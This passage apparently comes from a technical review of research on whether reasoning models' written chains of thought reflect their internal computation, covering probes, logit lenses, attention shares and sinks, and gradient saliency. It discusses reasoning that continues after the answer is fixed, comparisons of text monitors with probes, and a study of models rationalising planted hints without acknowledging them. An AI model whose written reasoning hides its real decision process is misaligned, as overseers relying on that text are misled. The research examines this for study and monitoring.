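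This is expected, since the lens estimates the next token, and the token after the end of a step normally starts a new sentence. In one maths chain, Qwen2.5-14B derived the bound of 16 that solves the problem, but the lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00 at that step. The probability rose to 1.00 only at the next step, which stated that the minimum value is 16.

Li and colleagues also removed the answer's direction from the model's internal state:

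h′ = h − α(h·d)d

Here h is the state, d is the answer token's direction in the unembedding, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. At α = 1 this deletes the component along d. At α = 10 it reverses the component and makes it nine times as large. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most, so the results are upper estimates.

The largest effect was in R1-32B on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched between right and wrong. On GPQA-Diamond the figure never exceeded 10%. The experiment is evidence that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show at what point in the text the answer became fixed.

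One ProsQA output collapsed into repetitions of "ump", which Li and colleagues identify as a fragment of the answer token. Several made-up category names share this fragment. If the lens measured the fragment's probability, a high value at the first step wouldn't show which category the model had chosen.

Two other checks altered the text. The first cut 2,088 chains at a confabulated step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but the confabulated step chosen was the one with the highest answer probability, so it should do better than a random one. Compared with a cut one or two steps away, which is a fairer baseline, the advantage was only 2.8 points. It was about 8 points on logical deduction and shuffled objects, and practically zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

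In the second, they left the chain whole but replaced one confabulated step with text of the same length from another chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. This is their best evidence that the models don't use these steps, but the contrast is small because the models could do without almost any single step. On PrOntoQA, though, replacing a "confabulated" step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

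They also point out that in 314 chains, the committed answer never changed during a confabulated step. The definition nearly guarantees this, because a step counts as confabulated only if the probability barely changes.

Agreement was lower where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 pairs of models and problem sets. This correlation depends on ProsQA and is +0.09 without it, so it is weak evidence that the text is generally least informative where it is most useful. Li and colleagues report near-zero accuracy on ProsQA without reasoning and over 94% with it. ProsQA questions normally offer two categories to choose from, so near-zero accuracy is far below chance. The direct prompts probably often failed to produce a usable answer, as with Kimi-K2.5.

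### Probes, forced answers and a reader

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, avoid the problem of wrong answers by trying to predict whatever the model will finally answer, right or wrong. They studied the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three methods at each point in the reasoning:

- An attention probe, trained on reasoning cut off at random points, predicts the final choice from the model's internal states.
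- A forced answer closes the reasoning and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option the model is heading for, or says that it can't tell.

On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave R1's final choice a probability above 90% throughout.

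Boppana and colleagues quantified this by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the chain. If the probe goes from 0.8 to 1.0 while the monitor goes from 0.2 to 1.0, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.6. If both go from 0.3 to 0.9, the difference is zero. They call reasoning performative when the difference is large. Their actual calculation also smooths the curves and averages over short stretches of the chain.

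| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, which still had about half its MMLU score on the hard set. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA, which could make GPQA answers seem to form later than they did. But the forced answers don't depend on the probes' training and also improved gradually, so that training can't explain the whole pattern.

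"Performative" is a strong word for the gap. The monitor was told not to solve the question itself and to withhold a prediction while the text was only listing options, so its accuracy had to start low, even on questions that a reader could answer without seeing any reasoning. The gap shows that the probe can detect a preference the text hasn't yet stated, but not that the model is pretending to think.

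Accuracy depended heavily on the type of probe. The attention probe averaged 88% for R1 on MMLU, while a linear probe reading one token at a time got 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels got 28%, which is about chance. The answer seems to be readable at certain tokens but not at most, so a study that reads only the ends of steps could easily miss it.

When the answer became readable also depended on model size. For the smallest distilled R1 model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. For the full R1, it was accurate almost immediately. Larger models probably encode more of the answers before they start generating the chain.

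Boppana and colleagues also looked for points where a model reconsiders, backtracks or has a sudden realisation. On a question about what a print command outputs in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer grew. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed, which looks like real reasoning.

Such turning points were less common in the 215 R1 chains where the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. These chains had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. That is still 44% of the rate in the other chains, which is too high to support the claim in the paper's abstract that turning points occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe. Turning points and probe shifts also didn't occur in a consistent order. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations tended to follow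 shifts in the probe, but the pattern was different for GPQA and for GPT-OSS.

### Stopping the reasoning early

If a probe can predict the answer partway through the reasoning, generation could stop there. Boppana and colleagues calculate that stopping R1 on MMLU once the probe was 95% confident would save 68% of the tokens and keep 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold would save half the tokens and also keep 97% of the accuracy. This suggests that even on hard questions, the model often continues reasoning long after the answer becomes predictable.

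The remaining text may still serve as a check. Someone who checks a sum usually gets the same result, but can't know that before checking. The small loss in accuracy suggests that the later steps occasionally correct a wrong answer. Jo (below) cites a stronger claim by Scalena and colleagues (2026), who report a sharp boundary in reasoning chains after which further steps no longer affect the outcome.

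### Arithmetic worked out on the page

The clearest contrary case is *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2026), which tested nine open models on small problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the models wrote out the steps (for this one, B = 5 and then A = 6) and solved nearly all of the problems.

Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000 more. No sum appeared in both sets, so the probes couldn't memorise results. The team counted a value as computed at the first position where some layer's probe was over 90% accurate.

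The best probe for Qwen2.5-7B found A in 17.9% of problems and B in 50.5% before the reasoning began, and both figures reached 100% during the reasoning. The other models showed the same pattern. For five of the nine models, accuracy on A before the reasoning was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that the probes were only predicting the most common digit. Each value became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it.

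When a problem included an extra variable that didn't affect the answer, the probes found its value in at most 44% of cases, even during the reasoning. The models apparently didn't finish calculations that the answer didn't require.

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the answer depended on the written steps. They replaced the model's hidden states with those from a second problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time, and counted a patch as successful if the output changed to the second problem's answer.

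Patches in the reasoning often succeeded, while patches in the question had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the successful patches were mostly in the equation the model was completing, or in the latest equation that contained a value it needed. For example, patching "B = 2 + 3" in the reasoning changed the next result, "B = 5", but patching the same equation in the question did almost nothing. In models outside the Qwen family, patching the question had a weak effect on this intermediate result.

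This is good evidence that the models used the written steps, but the set-up favours that result. The reasoning repeats every equation that matters, so the model can reach the answer without going back to the question. Kudo and colleagues also kept the written text fixed while they patched, so the experiment couldn't detect whether the question affects what the model writes. Their probes partly address this, because a model that hasn't worked out A in advance can't be writing its steps to fit it.

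### Decisions readable before the first reasoning token

On other tasks, the final choice is readable before the model has written anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on yes-or-no questions. It used the internal state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict the answer the model would give after reasoning.

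| Task | AUC before the reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 to 1.000 | −10.4 to +11.8 points |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.993 to 0.998 | −1.4 to +2.6 points |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | 0.808 to 0.961 | +7.4 to +11.2 points |
| Does this follow from the stated order? | 0.688 to 0.878 | −0.2 to +24.2 points |

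With reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe's AUC for the model's answers was 0.988. The probe must therefore have picked up the model's answer even on many questions the model got wrong, rather than just detecting the correct answer.

An answer can be readable and still be easy to overturn. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. But when they substituted reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism task changed, even though the probe had predicted these answers almost perfectly. The models initially favored one answer strongly and would probably have kept it if nothing in the text had contradicted it.

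Reasoning models also show early signs of some decisions. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. The predictions had an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks before the first reasoning token. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The early and late predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

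The dip could mean that the models became less confident in their first choice. However, it was measured with linear probes at single tokens, the kind that failed for R1, so the choice may just have been harder to read at that position.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that a probe at the first reasoning token could predict whether various reasoning models would refuse a request, with AUCs from 0.840 to 0.948. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses probes to predict, before the reasoning starts, whether a model will justify an answer suggested by a planted hint without acknowledging the hint.

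It is hard to know how much of this reflects a decision by the model rather than the content of the prompt. If a user asks for something plainly dangerous, or the list of tools is empty, the model's behavior is easy to guess from the prompt alone. The refusal study compared its probe with a classifier given only the first word of the reasoning, which is a poor control because that word contains little information about the request. A classifier given the whole prompt would be a better one.

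*Why2Speak* (2026) includes a text baseline and gets the opposite result. Its model decides whether to intervene or hold back. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted this decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely above the baseline's 0.631. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the decision was readable at the same position in the prompt with an AUC of 0.997.

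An early leaning can also be wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the correct answer is to drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and reasoning at length hardly helped.

Jo used an activation oracle to read the model's state just before it gave its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, although it usually answered "drive" on unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in 5 of the 6 runs that ended in "drive", as if the reasoning had overturned the first impression at the last moment. These results come from very few runs of a single question, and the oracle's accuracy varied with how it was asked. It recognised a recommendation to walk in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when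 asked openly what the model would answer.

### How far difficulty explains the differences

The usual way to reconcile these findings is by difficulty. On this view, the answer is readable early if the model can get it in a single forward pass, and otherwise it forms during the reasoning. Kudo and colleagues make this argument about an earlier version of Cox and colleagues' work. They point out that general knowledge is enough for the sports questions, whereas the logic questions have to be worked out, and the probe struggled on those much as it did on their arithmetic problems.

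The R1 results fit well across both question difficulty and model size. Difficulty matters relative to the particular model, since the same MMLU question can be simple recall for the full R1 but difficult for its smallest distilled version.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain when the answer becomes readable, though. Models can easily add 2 and 3 in a single pass, yet Kudo and colleagues' probes usually couldn't find B with close to full accuracy until the models were writing their steps. In *Why2Speak*, the same decision was readable at the same position when the model had to answer at once, but not when it was about to reason, even though the question was equally difficult in both modes. Training or the examples in the prompt may lead models to put off work they could do immediately and write it out later.

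Cox and colleagues' logic results also partly contradict the theory. Gemma 2 9B's answers were the easiest to predict in advance, with an AUC of 0.878, but the theory implies they should have been the hardest, because reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 24 points, more than any other's. For Gemma 2 2B, reasoning made no difference to accuracy, but the AUC was only 0.688. The smaller model may have been partly guessing, which would make its answers hard to predict whether or not they depended on the reasoning.

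The kind of model also seems to matter. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the answer was much less readable in advance on every task except anachronisms. Pushing the model's internal state towards the opposite answer had almost no effect, although this often worked on the other models. They suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on what it writes. GPT-OSS-120B's early answers on MMLU show that this can't be true of all questions, but the two studies used different kinds of probe and different tasks.

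ProsQA is the hardest case to fit into this pattern. According to Li and colleagues, the models fail at it without reasoning but settle on the answer almost as soon as they start reasoning. The first finding has a measurement problem in the direct-answer scores, and the second has one in the shared word fragments. Repeating the readings with a probe trained to distinguish the two candidate categories would show whether the models really settle on the answer that early.

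## How attention to reasoning tokens is measured, and what it can show

A lens or a probe can show that the answer is present at some position, but not how it got there. Information moves between positions only through attention, so the attention weights show which positions the model could have drawn on. In the egg problem, they could show whether the model, just before it answers, attends to "9 × 2 = 18" in its reasoning or to the numbers in the question.

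### From weights to shares

A head's attention weights add up to 1, and the attention share of a segment S is the part of that total that falls on S:

share(S) = average of Σ a(i, j), summing over all positions j in S

The average usually covers every answer token i, every head and every layer, and averaging over each of these loses information. Reasoning models often write out a short solution as their final answer, so most answer tokens are ordinary words. If only one of 50 answer tokens attends to the reasoning, a weight of 0.9 on that token adds only 0.018 to the share. R1-Llama-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single head that copies the answer can change the average over heads and layers by less than 0.001. Averaging over layers also mixes heads near the input, which may only be tracking punctuation, with heads in the middle layers that retrieve results.

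Length is a bigger problem. Suppose the question has 100 tokens, the reasoning has 400, and a head attends equally to all of them. The reasoning gets 80% of the attention although the head has no preference for it. An enrichment ratio corrects for this by dividing the share by the segment's fraction of the tokens:

enrichment(S) = share(S) / (n(S) / n)

Here n(S) is the number of tokens in the segment and n is the total. A ratio of 1 means the segment gets the same share of attention as it would if attention were uniform. Suppose the reasoning makes up 80% of the tokens and gets 60% of the attention, while the question makes up 20% and gets 40%. Their ratios are 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The reasoning gets more attention in total, but a question token gets about 2.7 times as much as a reasoning token on average.

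The ratio can also mislead in the other direction. If the model adds 4,000 tokens of checking that the head doesn't attend to, the shares stay at 60% and 40%, but the question's advantage per token rises from 2.7 to about 29, even though the head attends to the same tokens as before. It is therefore best to look at both the shares and the ratio.

### Attention sinks

Many heads give a large attention weight to a token that has almost nothing to do with the task. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines attention sinks as tokens that get a large weight but contribute little, so a large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

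One likely reason for attention sinks is that a head's weights have to add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to read. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks even in small models and on random token sequences, but not in models of up to a billion parameters whose attention lacked this constraint. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks keep the model from mixing too much information between positions. When a model had always seen a special start marker in training, removing the marker removed the sink. Models trained without a marker used whatever token came first as the sink. Small differences in how researchers prepare a prompt can therefore change the attention shares they measure.

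Suppose a head puts half its weight on a start marker and spreads the rest evenly over the 100 question tokens and 400 reasoning tokens. The result depends on what the researcher does with the marker:

| Start marker | Question share | Reasoning share | Question enrichment | Reasoning enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as part of the question | 60% | 40% | 2.98 | 0.50 |
| Counted separately | 10% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
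| Left out, other weights rescaled | 20% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the head seems to prefer the question by a factor of six. It has no preference at all.

Leaving out the first token doesn't always remove every attention sink. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) flagged any token that gets more than a set multiple of the average attention, and found further sinks at full stops, colons and line breaks. This test is the enrichment ratio applied to a single token. Long reasoning contains many line breaks, so sinks can inflate its share of attention too.

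### Heads that follow the reasoning

*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured attention shares in three distilled R1 models, using 100 competition maths problems and 100 general user queries for each. Answer tokens attended most to other answer tokens, then to the reasoning. The start marker, counted separately, got a noticeable share. The question got relatively little, and the markers that open and close the reasoning got almost none.

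They take the reasoning's share of attention as a sign that the reasoning plays a significant role in producing the answer. But they didn't adjust the shares for length, and they acknowledge that the question's share may have been low partly because the question was short. Chains from these models often run to thousands of tokens. If the reasoning made up 2,000 of 2,400 tokens and got 30% of the attention, its enrichment ratio would be only 0.36.

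The results for individual heads are more informative. Zhang and colleagues picked the ten heads in each model with the largest share from the answer to the reasoning, and called them reasoning-focus heads. Most were in the middle layers:

| Model | Layers with most of these heads | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 8–16 of 32 | 25–50% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14–22 of 28 | 50–79% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12–20 of 28 | 43–71% |

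Some heads near the input, such as one in the first layer of R1-Llama-8B, also directed a large share of their attention to reasoning tokens. These heads spread their attention almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation and prepositions, so their large shares mostly reflected the length of the reasoning.

The middle-layer heads behaved differently in plots by Zhang and colleagues, which covered one head per model on a few problems. When the model began its answer, the head attended to the start of the reasoning, and its attention moved forward through the reasoning as the answer went on. This makes a diagonal line on a plot with reasoning positions along one axis and answer positions along the other. The line often ended near words like "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished one solution and begun to check it or try another. Some plots had several parallel lines, apparently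 one for each attempt.

These plots are good evidence that the heads track specific content, since a head with only a length bias wouldn't produce a diagonal. The evidence for the link to "wait" is weaker. Some lines continued past the first such word, which Zhang and colleagues explain by saying that models can also reconsider in the middle of a solution. The claim is hard to test because there are explanations for both outcomes and only a few examples.

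Zhang and colleagues also compared the reasoning-focus heads with two known types. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just written "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B". Retrieval heads fetch relevant passages from a long context. The top ten heads of each type barely overlapped with the reasoning-focus heads, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign that the reasoning-focus heads do something new.

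However, an induction head would also trace a diagonal when the final answer restates the reasoning step by step. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that induction heads in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 often match more loosely, for example between translations or rhyming words. The standard test for induction misses this looser matching because it counts only exact repeats. Reasoning-focus heads could therefore be induction heads that match a step in the answer to a differently worded step in the reasoning.

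Zhang and colleagues suggest using reasoning-focus heads for debugging. In their example, R1-Qwen-1.5B was simplifying 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r). The right answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model left out the −24. In its reasoning, it wrote "C is 0", where C is the constant term. Averaged over all heads, attention at that point fell mostly on nearby words, but one reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. They conclude that the model confused the r³ term with the constant.

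The reasoning doesn't support this diagnosis. The model had already written the combined expression as 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, without the −24, before it commented on 0r³. "C is 0" is correct for that expression. The head may well show which tokens the model was using when it wrote "C is 0", but the mistake happened earlier.

### The order in which the answer follows the reasoning

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, turned the diagonal into a number. For each answer token, they rescaled the weights on the reasoning to add up to 1 and computed the average position, which they call the attention centroid:

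centroid(i) = Σ (j / T) × w(i, j), summing over the T reasoning tokens

Here w(i, j) is the rescaled weight of answer token i on reasoning token j. With four reasoning tokens, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a centroid of 0.40, and the same weights in reverse order give 0.85. If the first set belongs to an early answer token and the second to a late one, the centroid has moved forward.

The centroid doesn't show how attention is spread across the reasoning. Half the weight on the first token and half on the last gives 0.625, and so does uniform attention. The rescaling also removes any information about how much the answer draws on the reasoning, so a token that puts 1% of its attention there counts as much as one that puts 90% there.

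Chen and colleagues looked at the middle-to-late layers of R1-Llama-8B, R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K. In correct solutions, the centroid usually moved steadily forward, and attention kept returning to key steps such as constraints, plans and conclusions. They call this combination benign self-reading. In incorrect solutions, attention was more diffuse and irregular. Three people then judged plots for R1-Llama-8B, and a solution counted towards a category only if all three agreed:

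| Solutions | Benign pattern | No benign pattern | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random: correct | 159 | 12 | 2 |
| 200 at random: incorrect | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Balanced set: 50 correct | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Balanced set: 50 incorrect | 4 | 46 | 0 |

In the random sample, the pattern was strongly associated with correctness, appearing in 92% of correct solutions and 11% of incorrect ones. But the annotators judged the patterns by eye, so the result is reliable only if they didn't know which answers were correct.

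The pattern may also depend more on the reasoning itself than on how the model reads it. An easy problem tends to produce a short, orderly chain and a correct answer that repeats it in the same order. A hard problem produces false starts, so even a model that reads its reasoning well will jump around in it. One example from Chen and colleagues helps separate these explanations, because the reasoning reached the right result but the model still gave a wrong answer. The reasoning was long and full of second thoughts, and the model's attention centroid swung back and forth within one region of the text. More cases like this would be the best test of whether the way a model reads its reasoning matters.

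Chen and colleagues also tried to improve accuracy by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal states while it runs. To build the vector, they scored solutions by how benign their self-reading was, kept the best 80% of the correct ones and the worst 80% of the incorrect ones, and took the difference between the two groups' average states. Across their three main benchmarks, the largest gain over the unsteered model was 2.6 percentage points, on GSM8K, where R1-Llama-8B rose from 85.8% to 88.4%.

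Most of this gain doesn't depend on attention, because the same steering method already reached 87.5% without selection by self-reading. Selection improved on ordinary steering by 0.6 to 1.4 points across all models, methods and main benchmarks. It helped in every case, which is unlikely to be luck. However, part of this improvement may come from choosing the solutions from a larger pool. When Chen and colleagues used the same pool for both, selection only matched or slightly beat ordinary steering, though with fewer examples. The vectors also separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, so they may improve accuracy without changing how the model reads its reasoning.

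### Sentences that later reasoning returns to

Attention within the reasoning can also show which earlier steps the model goes back to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this in R1-Qwen-14B, using 20 solutions to 10 difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. They averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence got from later ones at least four sentences away.

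Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call them receiver heads. They find them using kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest:

kurtosis = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

With ten sentences, a head that attends to only one scores 8.1, while a head that attends equally to five and ignores the rest scores 1. Heads that scored high on half of the problems tended to score high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The 16 strongest receiver heads also attended most to similar sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads.

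Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first got 20, then converted the number to decimal and got 19, the correct answer. The receiver heads attended most to the sentences that started new calculations or stated key conclusions, and these sentences divided the solution into sensible parts.

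The method may favour short sentences. It averages over the tokens in each sentence, so a full stop that acts as an attention sink counts for more when there are few other tokens. If the full stop gets a weight of 0.1 and the other tokens get nothing, a 4-token sentence averages 0.025 and a 40-token one averages 0.0025. This could inflate the scores of expressions of doubt, which are often very short ("Hmm, let's see."). Position also affects the scores. Bogdan and colleagues point out that early sentences share attention with fewer others, while late ones receive more because they are closer to the sentences that follow. They found no sign that these position effects invalidated their results, but they didn't correct for them beyond ignoring the nearest sentences.

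One study compared attention with a measure of influence that doesn't depend on attention. It generated the rest of the solution 100 times with a sentence in place and 100 times with a replacement, then checked how the later sentences changed. The rank correlation between attention and influence was only 0.22. It was positive in 18 of 20 solutions, so attention contains some information about influence, but it is a poor guide to the importance of any particular sentence.

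Disabling receiver heads reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads in the same layers. With 512 of the model's 1,920 heads disabled, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 27.7% when they were receiver heads and to 37.3% when they were other heads. With 256 disabled, accuracy was 48.8% and 52.7%, and disabling 128 of either kind made no significant difference. Receiver heads seem to matter more, but most of the drop came from disabling so many heads of any kind.

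### Is attention an explanation?

Doubts about what attention shows predate reasoning models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined models that classify texts or answer questions, mostly BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions. The models had a single attention layer near the end. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, heavily weighted words should also score high on other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

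Neither held consistently. On the classification tasks, attention weights correlated with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would change the prediction, at only 0.08 to 0.47 on average. Jain and Wallace also searched for other weights that gave almost the same output. For one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as for patients with diabetes, whose medical notes contained a few telling words.

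Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model computes its attention weights with components trained jointly with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights by hand, separately for each text, doesn't show that any trained model would use the replacements. Some of the tasks also didn't need attention. On one news dataset, the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.964 with its own weights and 0.960 with uniform ones, which helps explain why changing the weights had little effect.

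Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, but the attention patterns were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They also gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. On film reviews, that model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to use different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

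The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide one plausible explanation among several. But they accept that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation should be cautious, because models with different attention can make the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar middle position in *Is Attention Interpretable?* After changing the attention weights of trained classifiers, they concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of how important inputs are to a model's decision.

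For studies of written reasoning, faithfulness matters more than plausibility, because a plausible picture of answer tokens attending to the reasoning would be just as easy to produce if the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

### What the weights leave out

Large language models work differently from the classifiers in this dispute, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But one of Jain and Wallace's results suggests a cause of the lower correlations that applies to both. When they used a much simpler network, in which each position held information only about its own word, the correlations with gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81. In a BiLSTM, each position also holds information about the words around it, so the weight on a position applies to that information too. A transformer repeats this mixing at every layer.

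*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposes attention rollout, a correction that follows the attention weights back through all the layers. Because each position also keeps its own vector, the method adds weight from each position to itself, usually half the total.

In a hypothetical two-layer model, the answer position puts 0.8 of its layer 2 attention on a reasoning token and 0.2 on the question, so the ordinary reasoning share is 80%. In layer 1, the reasoning token puts 0.9 of its attention on the question and 0.1 on itself, while the answer position attends only to itself. Rollout gives half the weight in each layer to the residual connection, so it assigns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.28 to the question, 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 to the reasoning token, and the remaining 0.5 to the answer position itself. Excluding the answer position, the question receives 56% of the weight and the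 reasoning token 44%.

Rollout still uses only the weights, so it ignores the length of the vectors a head reads. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the corresponding vector after the head had transformed it. They tested this on BERT, an earlier transformer that reads a whole text at once. Its heads put large weights on punctuation and special markers, but the vectors for those tokens were short, so they contributed little. For the marker that separates passages, weight and length had a correlation of −0.69.

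This is a better way to handle sinks than deleting all punctuation, since it would keep a full stop that contributes something. But length doesn't indicate content. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models told not to use a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the average attention share on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper calls attention a routing signal because it shows where a head reads, but not what the model does with the information.

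### Heads outside the task that revealed them

Researchers usually name a head after what it does in one kind of text. Luger and colleagues built an interactive tool to check how heads behave in general. Earlier work had found that one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps the model track line width. The same head also connected the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". Another head was known for picking the answer to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it seemed to have the more general role of finding whatever content the model was about to mention again.

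In a third example, from a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of "a", and the later head was comparing the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Calculating attention shares from the words alone would have counted this as attention to filler.

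Similarly, a head that attends to "9" in the egg problem may be reading something other than the number 9. Zhang and colleagues selected their reasoning-focus heads only by how the answer attends to the reasoning, so the name may not fit what these heads do elsewhere. The tool makes this easier to check for some open models, since Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*.

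### Weighting attention by its effect

Gradients offer a partial remedy, because they take into account what the rest of the model does with the information. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient:

saliency(t, k) = average over heads of |a(t, k) × ∂L(t) / ∂a(t, k)|

Here L(t) is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token it writes at position t. The gradient is the change in this loss per unit change in the weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 4 scores 0.2. A sink that has no effect on the output gets a score near zero, however large its weight.

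Xu and colleagues rescaled each token's scores to add up to 1, then averaged them over all pairs of tokens between two reasoning steps. Averaging corrects for length, as the enrichment ratio does. They compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and reported quantitative results for GPT-OSS-20B, R1-32B and QwQ-32B. In the lower layers, incorrect solutions depended mainly on the current step and its neighbours, and much less on the question and earlier steps. In the upper layers, the final answer in incorrect solutions depended more on itself and the last few steps, while correct answers kept a clearer link to earlier reasoning.

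This score is more relevant than a difference in raw attention, but it has weaknesses. The absolute value removes the sign, so a step that pushes the model towards a token can get the same score as one that pushes it away. Averaging favours short steps, because a step with the same total saliency but half as many tokens gets twice the score.

Gradients are especially hard to interpret when the model is confident in its answer. If it gives "18" a probability near 1, the loss is almost flat and all the gradients are close to zero, so rescaling them makes tiny differences look like a clear preference. If the model could get 18 from either the question or the reasoning, small changes in its attention to either one may also have little effect. Finding out which source it needs requires a larger intervention, such as blocking one source or replacing the internal states at that source's tokens,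 as Zhang and colleagues later did with reasoning tokens in the distilled R1 models.

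## How attention to the reasoning differs between tasks

If a model relies on its reasoning for some tasks but not for others, its attention might differ between them. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on medical and maths questions. The first version of their paper and a later one rank the two tasks in opposite orders, because the later version compares the real reasoning with a shuffled copy.

### A steeper fall on medical questions

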